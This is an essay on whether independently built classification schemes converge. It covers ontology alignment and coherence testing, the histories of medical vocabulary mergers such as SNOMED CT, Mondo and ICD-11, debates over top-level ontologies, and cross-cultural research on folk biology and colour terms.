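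In the later study, Rovai used a matcher to pair classes in IES with classes in other ontologies. It proposed 90 pairs, and the reviewer rejected five because the classes had the same name but different meanings. For example, an "element" in IES is anything that exists in space and time, whereas in the Building Topology Ontology (BOT) it is a component of a building.

The reviewer missed at least two more false friends, the pair of "event" classes and "floor". In the IES building vocabulary, a floor is a structure that people walk on, while in Brick it is a storey. That brings the total to at least 7 of 90, or 8%. The rate would probably be lower in anatomy, where nearly all identical names are correct matches.

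### Testing a merger with logic

A reasoner can detect some false matches by working out what they would imply. It can apply three tests to a merged ontology:

- Consistency: at least one possible state of affairs satisfies all the axioms.
- Coherence: every class could have a member. Formally, the axioms never imply C ⊑ ⊥, where C is a named class, ⊑ means "is a subclass of" and ⊥ is the empty class.
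- Conservativity: the merger never implies A ⊑ B for two classes of the same original ontology unless that ontology already implied it.

An incoherent merger can still be consistent. For example, Ana's and Ben's conflicting rules on the number of reviewers are consistent as long as the conference accepts nothing. A merger can also violate conservativity, as when a false match between two "Paper" classes added a subclass relation that Ana had never asserted and so committed her to accepting every submission.

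*Consistency Is Not Coherence* applies these tests to IES and HQDM. An expert had listed 13 close matches, ten between classes and three between relations such as "part of". Treating all 13 as exact equivalences produced a consistent merger, but it also made 100 more classes unable to have members and added 218 subclass relations within the original ontologies.

One correspondence caused all 100 empty classes. Even before HQDM is linked to another ontology, 39 of its 229 classes must be empty, because its conversion to a web format introduced axioms that conflict with its treatment of relationships as things in their own right. One of the 39 is "participant", which the expert had matched with "event participant" in IES. This equivalence made "event participant" and all its subclasses empty too, so nobody could be a witness, an accused person or an arresting officer. Linking "event participant"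 to "state" instead, one level higher in HQDM, reduced the number of newly empty classes from 100 to zero.

This kind of defect is easy to miss. In the later study, the HQDM class "asset" was also empty, but the reviewer did not notice this and the comparison of hierarchies did not reveal it. Rovai found that a single match with "asset" emptied 52 IES classes.

The tests can also miss false matches. IES has no axioms that prevent two classes from sharing members, so contradictions can arise only from axioms in the other ontology. In the later study, equating the two "event" classes triggered neither test.

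Two matches can each pass every test separately and still fail together. The mistake over "floor", for example, also passed both tests when Rovai merged IES with Brick alone. It showed up only when Rovai added BOT, which has a rule that nothing can be both a building component and a zone such as a storey. Combined with the mistake, that rule meant nothing could belong to five Brick classes, including "basement" and "rooftop".

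### Equivalent and one-way pairs

Engineers usually repair an incoherent merger by deleting correspondences between classes. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* instead changes the direction of the correspondences. For each pair, the procedure first tries to make the IES class a subclass of the HQDM class, moving up to a broader HQDM class if that fails a test. It then tries to make the HQDM class a subclass of the IES class. If both directions pass, the classes are equivalent. If the second fails, the reasoner lists the unwanted subclass relations it would create.

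| IES class | HQDM class | Result | Unwanted relations if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing | Thing | Equivalent | 0 |
| Element | Spatio-temporal extent | Equivalent | 0 |
| Event | Activity | Equivalent | 0 |
| Possible world | Possible world | Equivalent | 0 |
| Class of element | Class of spatio-temporal extent | Equivalent | 0 |
| Entity | Individual | One-way | 104 |
| State | State | One-way | 109 |
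| Period of time | Period of time | One-way | 1 |
| Particular period | Period of time | One-way | 5 |
| Event participant | State, replacing "participant" | One-way | Not applicable |

The three relations were also equivalent. The repaired merger keeps all 13 correspondences in some form, with no newly empty classes or unwanted subclass relations.

The large numbers in the last column come from a few differences. HQDM counts activities as individuals, while IES keeps events and entities on separate branches. If every HQDM individual were an IES entity, every kind of event in IES, such as an arrest or an assessment, would also become an entity. The reverse match for "period of time" fails because of one class, possible world, which HQDM counts as a period of time and IES does not.

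*Consistency Is Not Coherence* interprets the one-way results as places where the two standards disagree, which may be too strong. A conservativity violation shows only that IES does not imply a statement. Its developers may have rejected the statement, or they may never have written it down. Omission is quite likely because, as Rovai notes, the IES documentation describes the standard as "not intended for reasoning". The developers might readily accept, for example, that a possible world is a period of time.

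The number of equivalences also depends on the repair method. Given the same ten class matches, LogMap's repair tool made all of them one-way, from HQDM to IES. That merger also passed both tests, but it lost all five equivalences.

IES and HQDM both come from a tradition of data modelling that treats objects as extended in time, so we should expect them to agree on a good deal. Their five equivalent classes are therefore weak evidence that independent authors would choose the same categories, and their differences are more informative.

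### Are objects extended in time?

BFO, the ontology of very general categories that its own contributors applied inconsistently, comes from outside that tradition. It divides everything into continuants and occurrents, and nothing can be both. A continuant, such as a person or an aircraft, is wholly present at every moment of its existence. An occurrent, such as a flight, unfolds over time and has earlier and later parts.

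In IES and HQDM, by contrast, an aircraft itself extends through time, from its manufacture to its scrapping. The aircraft as it was last Tuesday is a part of it, much as a wing is. Philosophers call this view four-dimensionalism.

The obvious BFO counterpart for an IES entity is "material entity", which also covers people and aircraft. *Consistency Is Not Coherence* found that equating the two causes no problems on its own. But the full set of links also classes IES elements, events and states as BFO occurrents, because they all have parts at different times. IES entities are elements, so they become occurrents too. Material entities are continuants, which cannot be occurrents, so nothing could be an IES entity. The merger therefore leaves 101 classes that can have no members, including "aircraft" and "bank". Weakening the equivalence to a one-way link still leaves 100.

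Linking IES entities to a different BFO class, called "history", solves the problem without emptying any classes. A history is everything that happens to a material entity over its existence, so an aircraft in IES corresponds to an aircraft's history in BFO. The merger adds a relation between each object and its history, so that a computer can get from one to the other.

A person had to choose this link. The repair procedure can move a match only to broader classes, and "history" is on a different branch from "material entity". A matcher that compares names would also be unlikely to find the link, because "history" and "entity" share no words.

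### Errors, purposes and disagreements

Mismatches caused by errors are not evidence for or against convergence. The empty classes in HQDM are errors, as are the matches between the two kinds of event and between the two kinds of floor. Such errors can occur even when schemes share a source. The Open Energy Ontology contains its own copy of 35 BFO classes, but Rovai found that it contradicts the 2020 version of BFO even before anyone adds correspondences between them. This is probably because the two use different versions of the same categories.

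Schemes differ in how finely they divide things, and on what principle, mostly because they serve different purposes, as Dupré would expect. A purchasing department adding up its spending on electrical goods does not need ETIM's thousands of technical features, while an engineer looking for a particular switch does, and neither is mistaken about switches. The choice between a class for accepted papers and a record of decisions matters even less, because each organiser can work out what the other would have recorded.

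The one-way pairs in IES and HQDM are harder to classify because they raise the same difficulty as Davidson's ketch and yawl, and because the authors may simply have left something out.

The best candidate for a disagreement about the world is the one between BFO and the two British standards over whether objects have parts in time. It would remain even if both sides corrected every error and used their ontologies for the same job. But no observation could settle it. Both sides can record that an aircraft landed at noon, and they will make the same predictions about when it needs a new engine. The disagreement resembles Quine's choice between a rabbit and a stage in a rabbit's life, except that many metaphysicians think there is a fact about whether objects have such parts. Engineers can leave the question open, because they can translate records in either direction without losing anything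 as long as every object has exactly one history.

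## What happened when ontologies were merged?

Engineers can often leave two ontologies as they are and translate records between them. Merging them takes more work, because curators have to decide which classes to keep, where to put them, and who will settle later disputes. Several mergers of medical vocabularies have lasted for decades. Attempts to agree on a single ontology of the most general categories have mostly ended with several in use.

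### The UMLS Metathesaurus

The US National Library of Medicine began the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) in 1986. Its largest part, the Metathesaurus, gathers terms from nearly 200 vocabularies into more than three million concepts. If one vocabulary has "heart attack" and another has "myocardial infarction", the library's editors give both terms the same concept number. They don't try to reconcile the vocabularies' hierarchies. If one vocabulary files diabetes under hormonal disorders and another under metabolic disorders, the Metathesaurus keeps both placements and records the source of each.

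This avoids most disputes, because the library decides only which terms mean the same thing and leaves everything else to the owner of each vocabulary. But the combined hierarchy may not make sense as a whole. In 2001 Olivier Bodenreider, a researcher at the library, described loops in it, where someone who kept moving from a concept to a broader one could end up back at the start.

Two terms with the same concept number may also not be logically equivalent. *Logic-based assessment of the compatibility of UMLS ontology sources* took the equivalences between three ontologies in a 2009 edition and resolved the ambiguous ones. This left 2,454 of 3,024 links between the Foundational Model of Anatomy (FMA) and the NCI Thesaurus (81%), 4,995 of 9,072 between the FMA and SNOMED CT (55%), and 6,264 of 19,622 between the NCI Thesaurus and SNOMED CT (32%).

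Some of the discarded links were not mistakes. If two SNOMED CT entries share a concept number with one NCI class, they can't both be its exact equivalent unless they are equivalent to each other. But a stricter standard of sameness can evidently reduce the count of shared concepts by two-thirds, and some benchmarks for matching programs use answers from UMLS.

### SNOMED CT

SNOMED CT, the vocabulary for health records, is a full merger of two earlier vocabularies. *Categorization of allergic disorders in the new World Health Organization International Classification* traces it to SNOMED RT, from the College of American Pathologists, and the Read codes, from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The NHS contributed the latest version of its codes, Clinical Terms Version 3. The two organisations agreed to the merger in 1999 and published the first edition in 2002. Where both vocabularies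 had an entry with the same meaning, curators combined the two into one concept. They placed all the concepts in a single hierarchy with logical definitions.

The original vocabularies went out of use slowly. British doctors had years of records in Read codes and kept adding to them. The curators finished their first joint edition in 2002, but it took an instruction from the NHS, which funds general practices in England, to make those practices switch. The NHS required them to start moving to SNOMED CT in 2018, the same year it published the last edition of Clinical Terms Version 3.

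In April 2007 the college transferred its rights to a new not-for-profit body, now called SNOMED International and funded by member countries. According to its *SNOMED CT July 2026 International Edition* (2026), SNOMED International maintains the vocabulary's technical design, its concepts and the relationships between them, so it can settle any dispute about them. It has not removed every flaw from the vocabulary. *SNOMED CT standard ontology based on the ontology for general medical science* (El-Sappagh, Franda and colleagues, 2018) proposed putting the whole vocabulary under new general categories, partly so that a computer could check its definitions for consistency and find redundant entries.

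SNOMED CT also influences other systems. Its allergy terms follow a nomenclature from two associations of allergists, and the paper on allergic disorders recommends the way SNOMED CT represents allergies as an example for the International Classification of Diseases. If the two systems now represent allergies in the same way, the allergists' nomenclature may be the reason.

### Anatomies that joined and anatomies that did not

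Nobody merged the Foundational Model of Anatomy (FMA) with GALEN, the other ambitious ontology of anatomy from the 1990s, although human anatomy ought to be one of the easier subjects for a merger because everyone is describing the same body. GALEN came out of European research projects, and its developers wanted computers to use it for clinical records of diseases and operations, whereas the FMA describes only structure. *Neuroanatomical domain of the foundational model of anatomy ontology* explains that the FMA rests on an explicit theory of what anatomy is. The FMA covers more than the textbooks, in finer detail, and doesn't entirely match the anatomy that doctors learn in training.

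Two ontologies with the same classes can relate them differently if they were built for different purposes. For example, doctors classify pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, as a heart disease. Someone building an ontology for clinical records therefore has a reason to make the sac part of the heart, so that a search for heart diseases will find pericarditis, but someone describing only anatomical structure does not have that reason.

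In the early 2000s Songmao Zhang and Bodenreider aligned the FMA and GALEN by matching concepts that shared a name or synonym, then checking whether the matched concepts had compatible relations. If the FMA makes one structure part of another and GALEN does the same with their counterparts, both matches gain support, but if GALEN reverses the relation, at least one match is in doubt. Dragisic and colleagues describe a similar procedure in the early work on the mouse and human anatomies, and add that the synonyms came from UMLS, so those matches partly reflect the library's earlier decisions.

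The OAEI later used the two for its first anatomy tasks, but they have remained separate ontologies.

Uberon, by contrast, joined anatomy ontologies across species. Its developers, led by Christopher Mungall and Melissa Haendel, had a program generate classes from matches among existing ontologies and then corrected them by hand. In 2014 they reported that Uberon had absorbed four multi-species ontologies, which covered bony fish, amphibians, the vertebrate skeleton, and vertebrate organs with a common evolutionary origin. Separate development of all four stopped. Single-species ontologies, including the one for the mouse, continued, and Uberon links to them.

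Merging the ontologies required deciding when organs in different animals count as the same. Uberon groups organs mainly by structure and function, so its class "eye" covers both the compound eyes of insects and the camera-type eyes of vertebrates. A biologist interested in ancestry would object that human and octopus eyes both work like cameras but evolved separately. Uberon's curators can record common ancestry separately, but they don't require it for organs to belong to the same class. This let them put many species under one hierarchy, but the hierarchy doesn't distinguish organs that share ancestry from those that evolved separately, which matters a great deal to evolutionary biologists.

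### Mondo

Disease vocabularies had cross-references to each other long before anyone merged them, and these were part of the problem. *Mondo* (Vasilevsky, Toro and colleagues, 2025) follows every link from Refsum disease, a rare metabolic disorder, across five vocabularies and reaches infantile Refsum disease, Zellweger syndrome and neonatal adrenoleukodystrophy, which are not the same illness as the adult disease. Each link is only slightly imprecise, but the errors add up. Matching diseases by name is also unreliable, since two vocabularies give "Hoffman syndrome" as an exact synonym for entirely different diseases.

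Mondo merges 21 of these resources. *A Simple Standard for Sharing Ontological Mappings (SSSOM)* describes a program that Mondo's curators used. The program takes two ontologies and a list of possible correspondences, each with a probability, and looks for the most probable logically coherent combination. The curators also require that no outside term match more than one Mondo term, which prevents the kind of drift that began at Refsum disease. In the merged hierarchy, adult Refsum disease has its own place, and "infantile Refsum disease" is a synonym for one type of another disorder.

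Mondo reduces about 100,000 source entries to just over 25,000 concepts, or roughly four entries per concept. These entries are not all independent evidence for a concept, because MedGen's team supplies both Mondo's links to UMLS and its links to MedGen, a US government database of genetic conditions. There are exactly 21,272 links in each set.

The sources also complement each other. The number of Mondo entries with exact matches in the Disease Ontology is about half the number of human diseases in Mondo. For the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, the proportion is only about 5%. *The Monarch Initiative in 2019*, an earlier account by Mondo's makers, explains that they relied on the NCI Thesaurus to classify cancers, on the Orphanet database for rare diseases and on OMIM for inherited ones. Much of the merger therefore combined sources that covered different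 diseases, which requires less agreement than reconciling competing classifications of the same diseases.

When sources disagree, Mondo's curators keep both classifications if they can. Geneticists tend to group diseases by gene, and clinicians by symptoms, so a disease can have several parent categories. Diabetes mellitus belongs to both disorders of the hormone-producing pancreas and disorders of glucose metabolism. Over 100 severe childhood epilepsies, each with its own genetic cause, are grouped under one clinical heading.

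Some questions allow only one answer, such as whether a term names a real disease. To answer them, curators consult the literature, specialists and sometimes patients' groups, and publish the discussion for anyone to challenge. They also revise their answers. In 2024 Mondo listed two kinds of alpha thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. In 2025 its curators adopted a fuller classification after working with a panel of geneticists.

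More than 100 specialists from over 25 institutions contribute to Mondo, but they can't make hospitals or databases adopt it. The source vocabularies all continue, and once a month a program compares Mondo with their latest versions and proposes matches for curators to review. The curators also routinely use AI systems, including Claude and Copilot, to analyse requests, suggest solutions and edit the ontology, with a person involved each time. Some of Mondo's content therefore now comes from language models.

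### The common ontology for SNOMED CT and ICD-11

The World Health Organization (WHO) maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which countries use to report causes of death and illness. When work began on the eleventh revision, ICD-11, its designers wanted a formal ontology to define its terms. *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure* (Chute and Çelik, 2022) dates the proposal to 2007. In 2010, WHO and the owners of SNOMED CT agreed to work together, and their joint group decided to build the ontology from part of SNOMED CT. Each system would keep its own codes, but both would be based on the same concepts.

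The group soon found that an ICD category is a different sort of thing from a SNOMED CT concept. Statisticians want to count each case once, so the categories in an ICD list must not overlap. Schulz, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *What’s in a Class?*, give the example of hypertensive heart disease, which ICD puts in its chapter on the circulation, while high blood pressure caused by pregnancy belongs in the chapter on pregnancy. With ¬ for "not", a logical definition would be:

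hypertensive heart disease (ICD) ≡ hypertensive heart disease (SNOMED CT) ⊓ ¬gestational hypertension (SNOMED CT)

This gets the statistics right, but it has the absurd consequence that a computer could infer something about pregnancy from every record with that code, even though the doctor who chose the code may never have considered pregnancy. Schulz and colleagues preferred a query, which selects codes without asserting anything about a patient. The query collects the codes under hypertensive heart disease and subtracts those under disorders of pregnancy.

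Another difficulty is that ICD lists suspected, probable and confirmed rabies as kinds of rabies, even though a patient with suspected rabies may not have the disease. It does this because doctors have to act on a suspicion. Schulz and colleagues conclude that ICD's categories classify diagnostic statements rather than diseases, and warn that making them follow the rules of an ontology could make ICD less useful.

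The joint group went ahead on that basis. By 2015 it had compared 16,751 ICD-11 entries with SNOMED CT, about 43% of the total at the time. Rodrigues, Robinson and colleagues, in *Semantic Alignment between ICD-11 and SNOMED CT*, report these results:

| What the ICD-11 entry needs | Entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: a SNOMED CT concept already matches | 8,354 | 50% |
| A new SNOMED CT concept | 4,933 | 29% |
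| An expression that combines existing concepts | 1,061 | 6% |
| No exact match possible: a residual or grouping category | 1,487 | 9% |
| Further discussion or changes to SNOMED CT's model | 916 | 5% |

Rodrigues and colleagues add the first three rows and conclude that SNOMED CT could represent about 85% of the entries. That figure overstates convergence, because nearly a third of the entries would first need a new concept added to SNOMED CT. The compound expressions are better evidence of convergence. For example, SNOMED CT had no concept for a blockage of the internal auditory artery, but it could combine its concept of a blocked artery with the artery's location.

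The membership of a residual category, such as "other specified" cancers of the liver, depends on what else ICD lists. The category would shrink if WHO gave one of those cancers its own code, so no fixed concept elsewhere could match it.

*The rendering of human phenotype and rare diseases in ICD-11* describes the common ontology as a compelling prototype that was "never completed for resource reasons". WHO and SNOMED International then tried a more modest pilot map of one chapter between September 2021 and August 2022. Two people made each match independently and then settled their differences. *Promoting interoperability between SNOMED CT and ICD-11* (Fung, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that 59% of 637 ICD-11 entries on hormonal and metabolic diseases had an exact match in SNOMED CT. In the other direction, 32% of 1,893 SNOMED CT concepts had an exact match in ICD-11, or 47% if combinations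 of ICD-11 codes count. We should expect these lower figures if SNOMED CT divides the same diseases more finely. Fung and colleagues advise both organisations to reconsider the original plan of building SNOMED CT into ICD-11.

WHO and SNOMED International seem to be linking ICD-11 and SNOMED CT rather than merging them into a shared set of concepts. In October 2024, WHO (2024) described the partners as exploring a framework for linking the two systems. SNOMED International's partnership page, *World Health Organization*, mentions a draft automated map and an agreement that both sides still have to revise. WHO's *ICD-11 Implementation*, updated in December 2025, says the results of the mapping work "are still under discussion and are not guaranteed". WHO lists published mappings between ICD-11 and both Orphanet and MedDRA, a vocabulary for drug safety, but none to SNOMED CT. WHO's *ICD-11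 2026 Release* (2026) also says that mappings "do not redefine meaning".

ICD-11's design included a common biomedical ontology, but the joint version with SNOMED CT never got beyond a prototype. Descriptions of the design can suggest otherwise. The overview *ICD-11*, for instance, lists the ontology as one of the classification's three parts.

### Categories above every subject

Top-level ontologies contain only the most general categories, such as object, process and quality. If everyone placed their own classes under the same general categories, ontologies of particular subjects should become easier to merge.

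Cyc is the oldest large attempt to write down general knowledge for computers. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984, with a single team and a single set of categories. The team found it impractical to make all the entries agree, even though it controlled every one, and by the early 1990s it had divided them into contexts called microtheories. Statements within one microtheory have to be consistent, but two microtheories can contradict each other. For example, a microtheory about the real world can contain "vampires do not exist" while one about the novel *Dracula* contains "Dracula is a vampire."

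In 2000 the IEEE, a professional association that publishes engineering standards, set up a working group to write a Standard Upper Ontology. Ian Niles and Adam Pease proposed the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO), which they had assembled from published theories of time, of parts and wholes, and of boundaries and holes. Some of the theories conflicted, so Niles and Pease had to choose between them. SUMO puts objects and processes on separate branches, which excludes the view that objects are extended in time. Other members backed rival proposals, including an ontology built on that view and a framework for holding many theories at once. The group never approved a standard, though SUMO continued as an independent project.

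Italian researchers published DOLCE in 2003 as the first item in a planned library of top-level ontologies, each with its assumptions spelled out so that users could compare them. They did not want it to become a universal standard. DOLCE sets out the categories behind everyday language and common sense. For example, it counts a statue and its clay as two things in the same place, because we can say that squashing the clay destroys the statue but not the clay.

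Barry Smith and other developers of the Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) instead wanted categories for what exists according to science, regardless of what people's language suggests. They also wanted everyone to use the same categories.

### One standard or several?

One argument for a single standard is that it requires fewer alignments. Linking every pair among n ontologies takes n(n − 1)/2 alignments, which is 4,950 for 100 ontologies. If all 100 fit under one top-level ontology, 100 alignments are enough, and each new ontology adds only one more.

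This would justify any common standard. In *Ontological Realism* (2010), Smith and Werner Ceusters gave a further reason for preferring BFO. They argued that the terms in a scientific ontology should stand for kinds of things in the world, not for concepts in people's minds. Two laboratories may have different concepts of a cell, but they study the same cells, so they can resolve conflicts between their ontologies by learning more about cells. If ontologies only record concepts, each laboratory can be right about its own concept, and neither has a reason to change it.

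Critics doubt that the realism is needed. Gary Merrill replied in the same year that scientists can agree on definitions and evidence without a theory about which general kinds really exist. The realist argument is also weakest for BFO's own categories, because biologists can discover that they have misclassified a cell, but no experiment will reveal whether an aircraft has parts in time. BFO and the British defence standards disagreed on that question. And a common standard helps only if people apply it in the same way. BFO's own contributors often didn't when Stevens and colleagues asked them to classify everyday things. A defender can answer that most users would never face such choices, because specialists would already have put a class like "tourist" in the right place.

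The European Union funded the OntoCommons project from 2020 to 2023 to help manufacturers share data. The project took the pluralist approach, connecting BFO and DOLCE with a third top-level ontology, EMMO, which comes from materials science and treats objects as extended in time. Manufacturers could keep whichever ontology suited their work and exchange data through the connections.

Pluralists can argue that the differences between top-level ontologies are mostly choices about how to describe things, so making one compulsory would force many people to rewrite sound ontologies without correcting any error. Using three top-level ontologies instead of one would add only three links, those between the top levels, to the 100 needed to connect 100 subject ontologies. The main drawback is that a mistake in one of those three links affects everything below it. In one case, a plausible match between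 two general classes left "aircraft" and "bank" unable to have any members.

International standards bodies have so far declined to choose a single top-level ontology. The first part of ISO/IEC 21838, from 2021, lists requirements for a top-level ontology, including clear definitions and axioms that a computer can process. Later parts present BFO, DOLCE and the University of Toronto's TUpper as ontologies that meet them. In early 2024, however, the US defence department and intelligence agencies made BFO, together with a set of more specific ontologies that extend it, their baseline for new ontology work.

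### The subject or the institution?

This history seems at first to favour Boyd. On that reading, doctors and biologists managed to merge their ontologies because bodies and diseases constrain how anyone can usefully describe them, while nothing comparable constrained the top-level projects. A more cynical explanation is that mergers succeed when one institution pays for them and can make people use the result.

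| Case | Concrete subject? | One institution pays and can enforce? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNOMED RT and Clinical Terms Version 3 | Yes | Yes, within the NHS | One vocabulary |
| Uberon | Yes | No, research grants only | One ontology; single-species ones continue |
| Mondo | Yes | No, research grants only | One ontology; all sources continue |
| FMA and GALEN | Yes | No | Separate |
| SNOMED CT and ICD-11 | Mostly | No, two owners | Separate |
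| IEEE Standard Upper Ontology | No | No | No standard |
| Cyc | Partly | Yes | One system with conflicting contexts |
| BFO in US defence and intelligence | No | Yes | One required standard |

Both explanations predict SNOMED CT's creation and the IEEE group's failure, so those cases can't help us decide between them. We need cases where a concrete subject had no institution behind its merger, or an abstract subject did. Three such cases favour the institutional explanation. The FMA and GALEN describe the same body but remained separate. SNOMED CT and ICD-11 cover largely the same diseases, but work on their common ontology ran out of resources. BFO's categories are as abstract as any, and it became a requirement where one government could impose it.

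The evidence from ICD-11 is harder to interpret than it looks because the two systems also have different purposes. Even with unlimited money, the joint group would have had to deal with suspected rabies and the "other specified" categories. But money and ownership also mattered. WHO supplies ICD-11 as a complete system that needs no other terminology, and SNOMED International has its own members to serve, so either can do without the other. Neither could order the other to give way, whereas the NHS could order general practices to change their codes.

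Uberon and Mondo show that ontologies can be merged without enforcement. Nobody could compel the owners of the fish and amphibian ontologies to stop developing them separately. The mergers did need money for curators, and the merged ontologies had to be useful enough that people chose to adopt them. Mondo's curators made adoption easier by accepting several classifications of the same disease, and Uberon's by leaving ancestry out of their definitions.

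Two schemes can differ even when the same organisation owns both. WHO has one list of body parts in ICD-11 and another in the ICF, its classification of disability. *Harmonization of ICF Body Structures and ICD-11 Anatomic Detail* compared them. Software found an identical ICD-11 entry for 113 of the 218 ICF entries (52%). Three experts then worked separately on the other 105 and proposed 50, 55 and 36 equivalents. Even if each equivalent belonged to a different ICF entry, ICD-11 would cover only 68% to 77% of the ICF list, depending on the expert. Body parts are about as concrete as a subject can be, yet the lists still differ, presumably because nobody had made it their job to harmonise them.

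Most vocabularies never merge with another. *Report of the HIMSS-SIIM Enterprise Imaging Community Data Standards Evaluation Workgroup* considers eleven that might serve as a standard for naming body parts in medical imaging. Two no longer existed independently, because a radiology vocabulary had merged with LOINC, a standard for naming laboratory tests and other observations, and ICD-11 had taken in a dermatology one. In both cases, a larger standard run by an established organisation absorbed a specialist one.

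Whether a merger happens therefore seems to depend mostly on institutions. The subject matter has more influence on how people settle disagreements. Mondo's curators could separate adult from infantile Refsum disease because the two have different biological causes, and a later discovery could prove the curators wrong. Boyd would expect this. The evidence supported grouping diseases both by gene and by symptom, so the curators kept both groupings, as Dupré would recommend. Niles and Pease had no evidence about whether objects extend through time, so they had to choose, and people who disagreed wrote other ontologies.

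For the same reason, we can't judge how far the sources had converged by whether a merger succeeded. SNOMED CT and ICD-11 never merged, yet 59% of the ICD-11 entries in the pilot had an exact match. The American agencies now have a common standard, but we can't infer from their decision how many of BFO's categories their analysts would have arrived at on their own.

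## Do cultures that developed apart arrive at the same concepts?

People who write ontologies mostly share a language and a scientific education, and either could explain why they agree. Hunters in New Guinea and Maya farmers in Guatemala have much less in common, both with those people and with each other. Researchers have compared how distant cultures classify living things, colours and relatives, and how the meanings of their everyday words relate. The cultures agree closely on large animals and plants, partly on colours, and much less on how word meanings relate.

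### Birds, trees and insects

In the late 1920s the biologist Ernst Mayr collected birds in New Guinea with the help of local hunters. He wrote down each bird's scientific name and the hunters' name for it. Mayr later told the Academy of Achievement that he collected 137 species at his first site and that the hunters had 136 names for them, because they did not tell apart two small green warblers.

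The hunters had presumably not learned their categories from zoologists, and their purposes differed from Mayr's. He wanted specimens, while the hunters, he told Web of Stories, kept no domestic animals and ate the birds they shot. Their agreement therefore favours Boyd's natural kinds over Dupré's view that categories follow purposes. But the evidence is one man's recollection of one site. A single site is also an easy test, because the most conspicuous species in any one place usually have no close relatives there to confuse them with (Atran 1998, *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*).

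Atran argues that people everywhere sort living things into the same few ranks, for which the anthropologist Brent Berlin established the standard names:

| Rank | Examples |
|---|---|
| Folk kingdom | animal, plant |
| Life form | bird, fish, tree, bush |
| Generic species | robin, shark, oak, gnat |
| Folk specific | white oak, poodle |
| Folk varietal | swamp white oak, toy poodle |

On this account, the ranks are universal, but the groups at each rank vary between cultures. The middle rank, generic species, has by far the most groups and fits scientific biology best. For large vertebrates and flowering plants, a generic species often corresponds to a scientific species or genus. The fit is worse for creatures that people find harder to tell apart. "Bat" covers a whole scientific order, and people often lump insects and other invertebrates into even broader groups.

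Below the middle rank, people subdivide the kinds that matter to them. English speakers have names for many kinds of apple and cat. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala distinguish red mahogany from white mahogany, although the red wood seems no redder than the white. They prefer the red for its deeper grain. Atran links the names to a tradition that associates red with the east wind, which brings rain, and white with the deceptive north wind. People can also classify culturally important species outside the usual life forms, as the Maya do with maize and the Karam of New Guinea do with the cassowary, a large flightless bird.

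Atran also compared how lowland Maya and Midwestern Americans reason about living things. If one cow can catch a disease, we readily expect that other cows can too, but not that all mammals can. Both groups preferred to generalise at the level of generic species, even though the Americans knew little about most species at that level. Atran infers that people are born with a tendency to treat this level as special. The Americans could instead have learned from books and conversation that names like "robin" and "oak" are good guides to what an organism is like.

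The agreement does not extend to every kind of reasoning. In *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran describe an experiment in which American undergraduates and Itza' elders drew different kinds of inference about mammals. The two groups also differed in age, schooling, literacy and livelihood, so the experiment could not show which of these differences was responsible.

### Colour words

Colours shade into one another, so light has no obvious boundary between green and blue. In 1969 Berlin and Paul Kay published a study of colour words in 20 languages. They counted only basic colour terms, which are single words that come readily to mind, do not name a shade of another colour, and apply to more than a few kinds of object. "Blonde" doesn't count because English speakers use it mainly for hair and wood. *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* reports that they found different numbers of basic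 terms across languages, but boundaries that tend to fall in similar places. Berlin and Kay proposed that there are eleven universal categories and that languages acquire them in a set order of seven stages.

Many of those 20 languages belong to large societies with long histories of contact. To reach more isolated groups, Berlin, Kay and William Merrifield carried out the World Color Survey between 1976 and 1980. It covered 110 unwritten languages from small, non-industrial societies and sampled an average of 24 speakers of each, according to *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*. Each person named 330 coloured chips (40 hues at 8 levels of lightness, plus 10 shades from black to white) and picked the best example of each colour word. Across the survey, the best examples cluster around the English red, green, yellow, blue, black and white,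 according to *Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation*.

Colour boundaries vary more across languages. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* gives two examples. Zuni, a language of New Mexico, has one word that covers both yellow and orange. We can build that category by combining two English ones, so the two languages differ here only in how finely they divide colours. Berinmo, from Papua New Guinea, differs more deeply. It has one word for most of English green and blue, and another for part of green along with yellow and orange. No combination of English categories matches either word, because the boundary between the two words runs through the middle of green.

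Even people who speak the same language may disagree about colour names. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*, Lindsey, Brown and colleagues (2016) found that the Hadza, a group of hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, left many colours unnamed and agreed little on the names of most others. But when the researchers analysed how individuals used their words, they found early forms of the categories that are common elsewhere. *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable* (2026) describes the same general pattern, in which people agree on a category's typical colours but not on its boundaries.

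### Simplicity and accuracy

One explanation for partial agreement is that languages have to balance having few words, which makes them easy to learn, against having many, which lets listeners work out more precisely what a speaker means. Kemp and Regier (2012), in *Kinship categories across languages reflect general communicative principles*, calculated that the world's systems of kinship terms come close to the best possible trade-off.

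Suppose a language has two words for a person's four grandparents and applies each word to two of them. It could divide them by sex, as English does, or by side of the family. It could also use one word for the mother's mother and father's father, and the other for the remaining two. All three systems are equally informative, since each word leaves the listener with two candidates, but the third takes longer to define. If nothing else matters, we should expect languages to prefer the first two.

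Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, apply the idea to colour. In their model, M is the colour a speaker has in mind, W is the word the speaker chooses, and Y is the chip the listener has to identify. An efficient language minimises:

I(M;W) − β × I(W;Y)

The first term is complexity, which is how much information the words carry about the speaker's colour. If all 330 chips were equally likely, a language with one word would have a complexity of 0 bits, one with two words that split the chips equally would have 1 bit, and one with a separate word for each chip would have log₂ 330, or about 8.4 bits. The second term is accuracy, which is how much the listener learns about the chip from the word. The number β sets the weight given to accuracy relative to complexity. When β is 1 or less, a single word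 is best, and as β rises, the best system has more categories.

Zaslavsky and colleagues tested this on data from the World Color Survey and American English. They chose a β for each language and compared its colour words with the ideal system for that β. The average difference was 0.18, on a scale where 0 means identical. An earlier version of the theory, which measured complexity by counting colour words, scored 0.47. Differences in β can therefore account for much of the variation between languages.

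Two languages can both be efficient without having the same concepts. A language with three colour words and one with eleven may each be ideal for its own β. The theory narrows the range of likely systems, but something else has to determine which one a society uses. In a comment on the kinship study, Levinson (2012) points to the social functions of kinship terms and to inheritance from earlier cultures.

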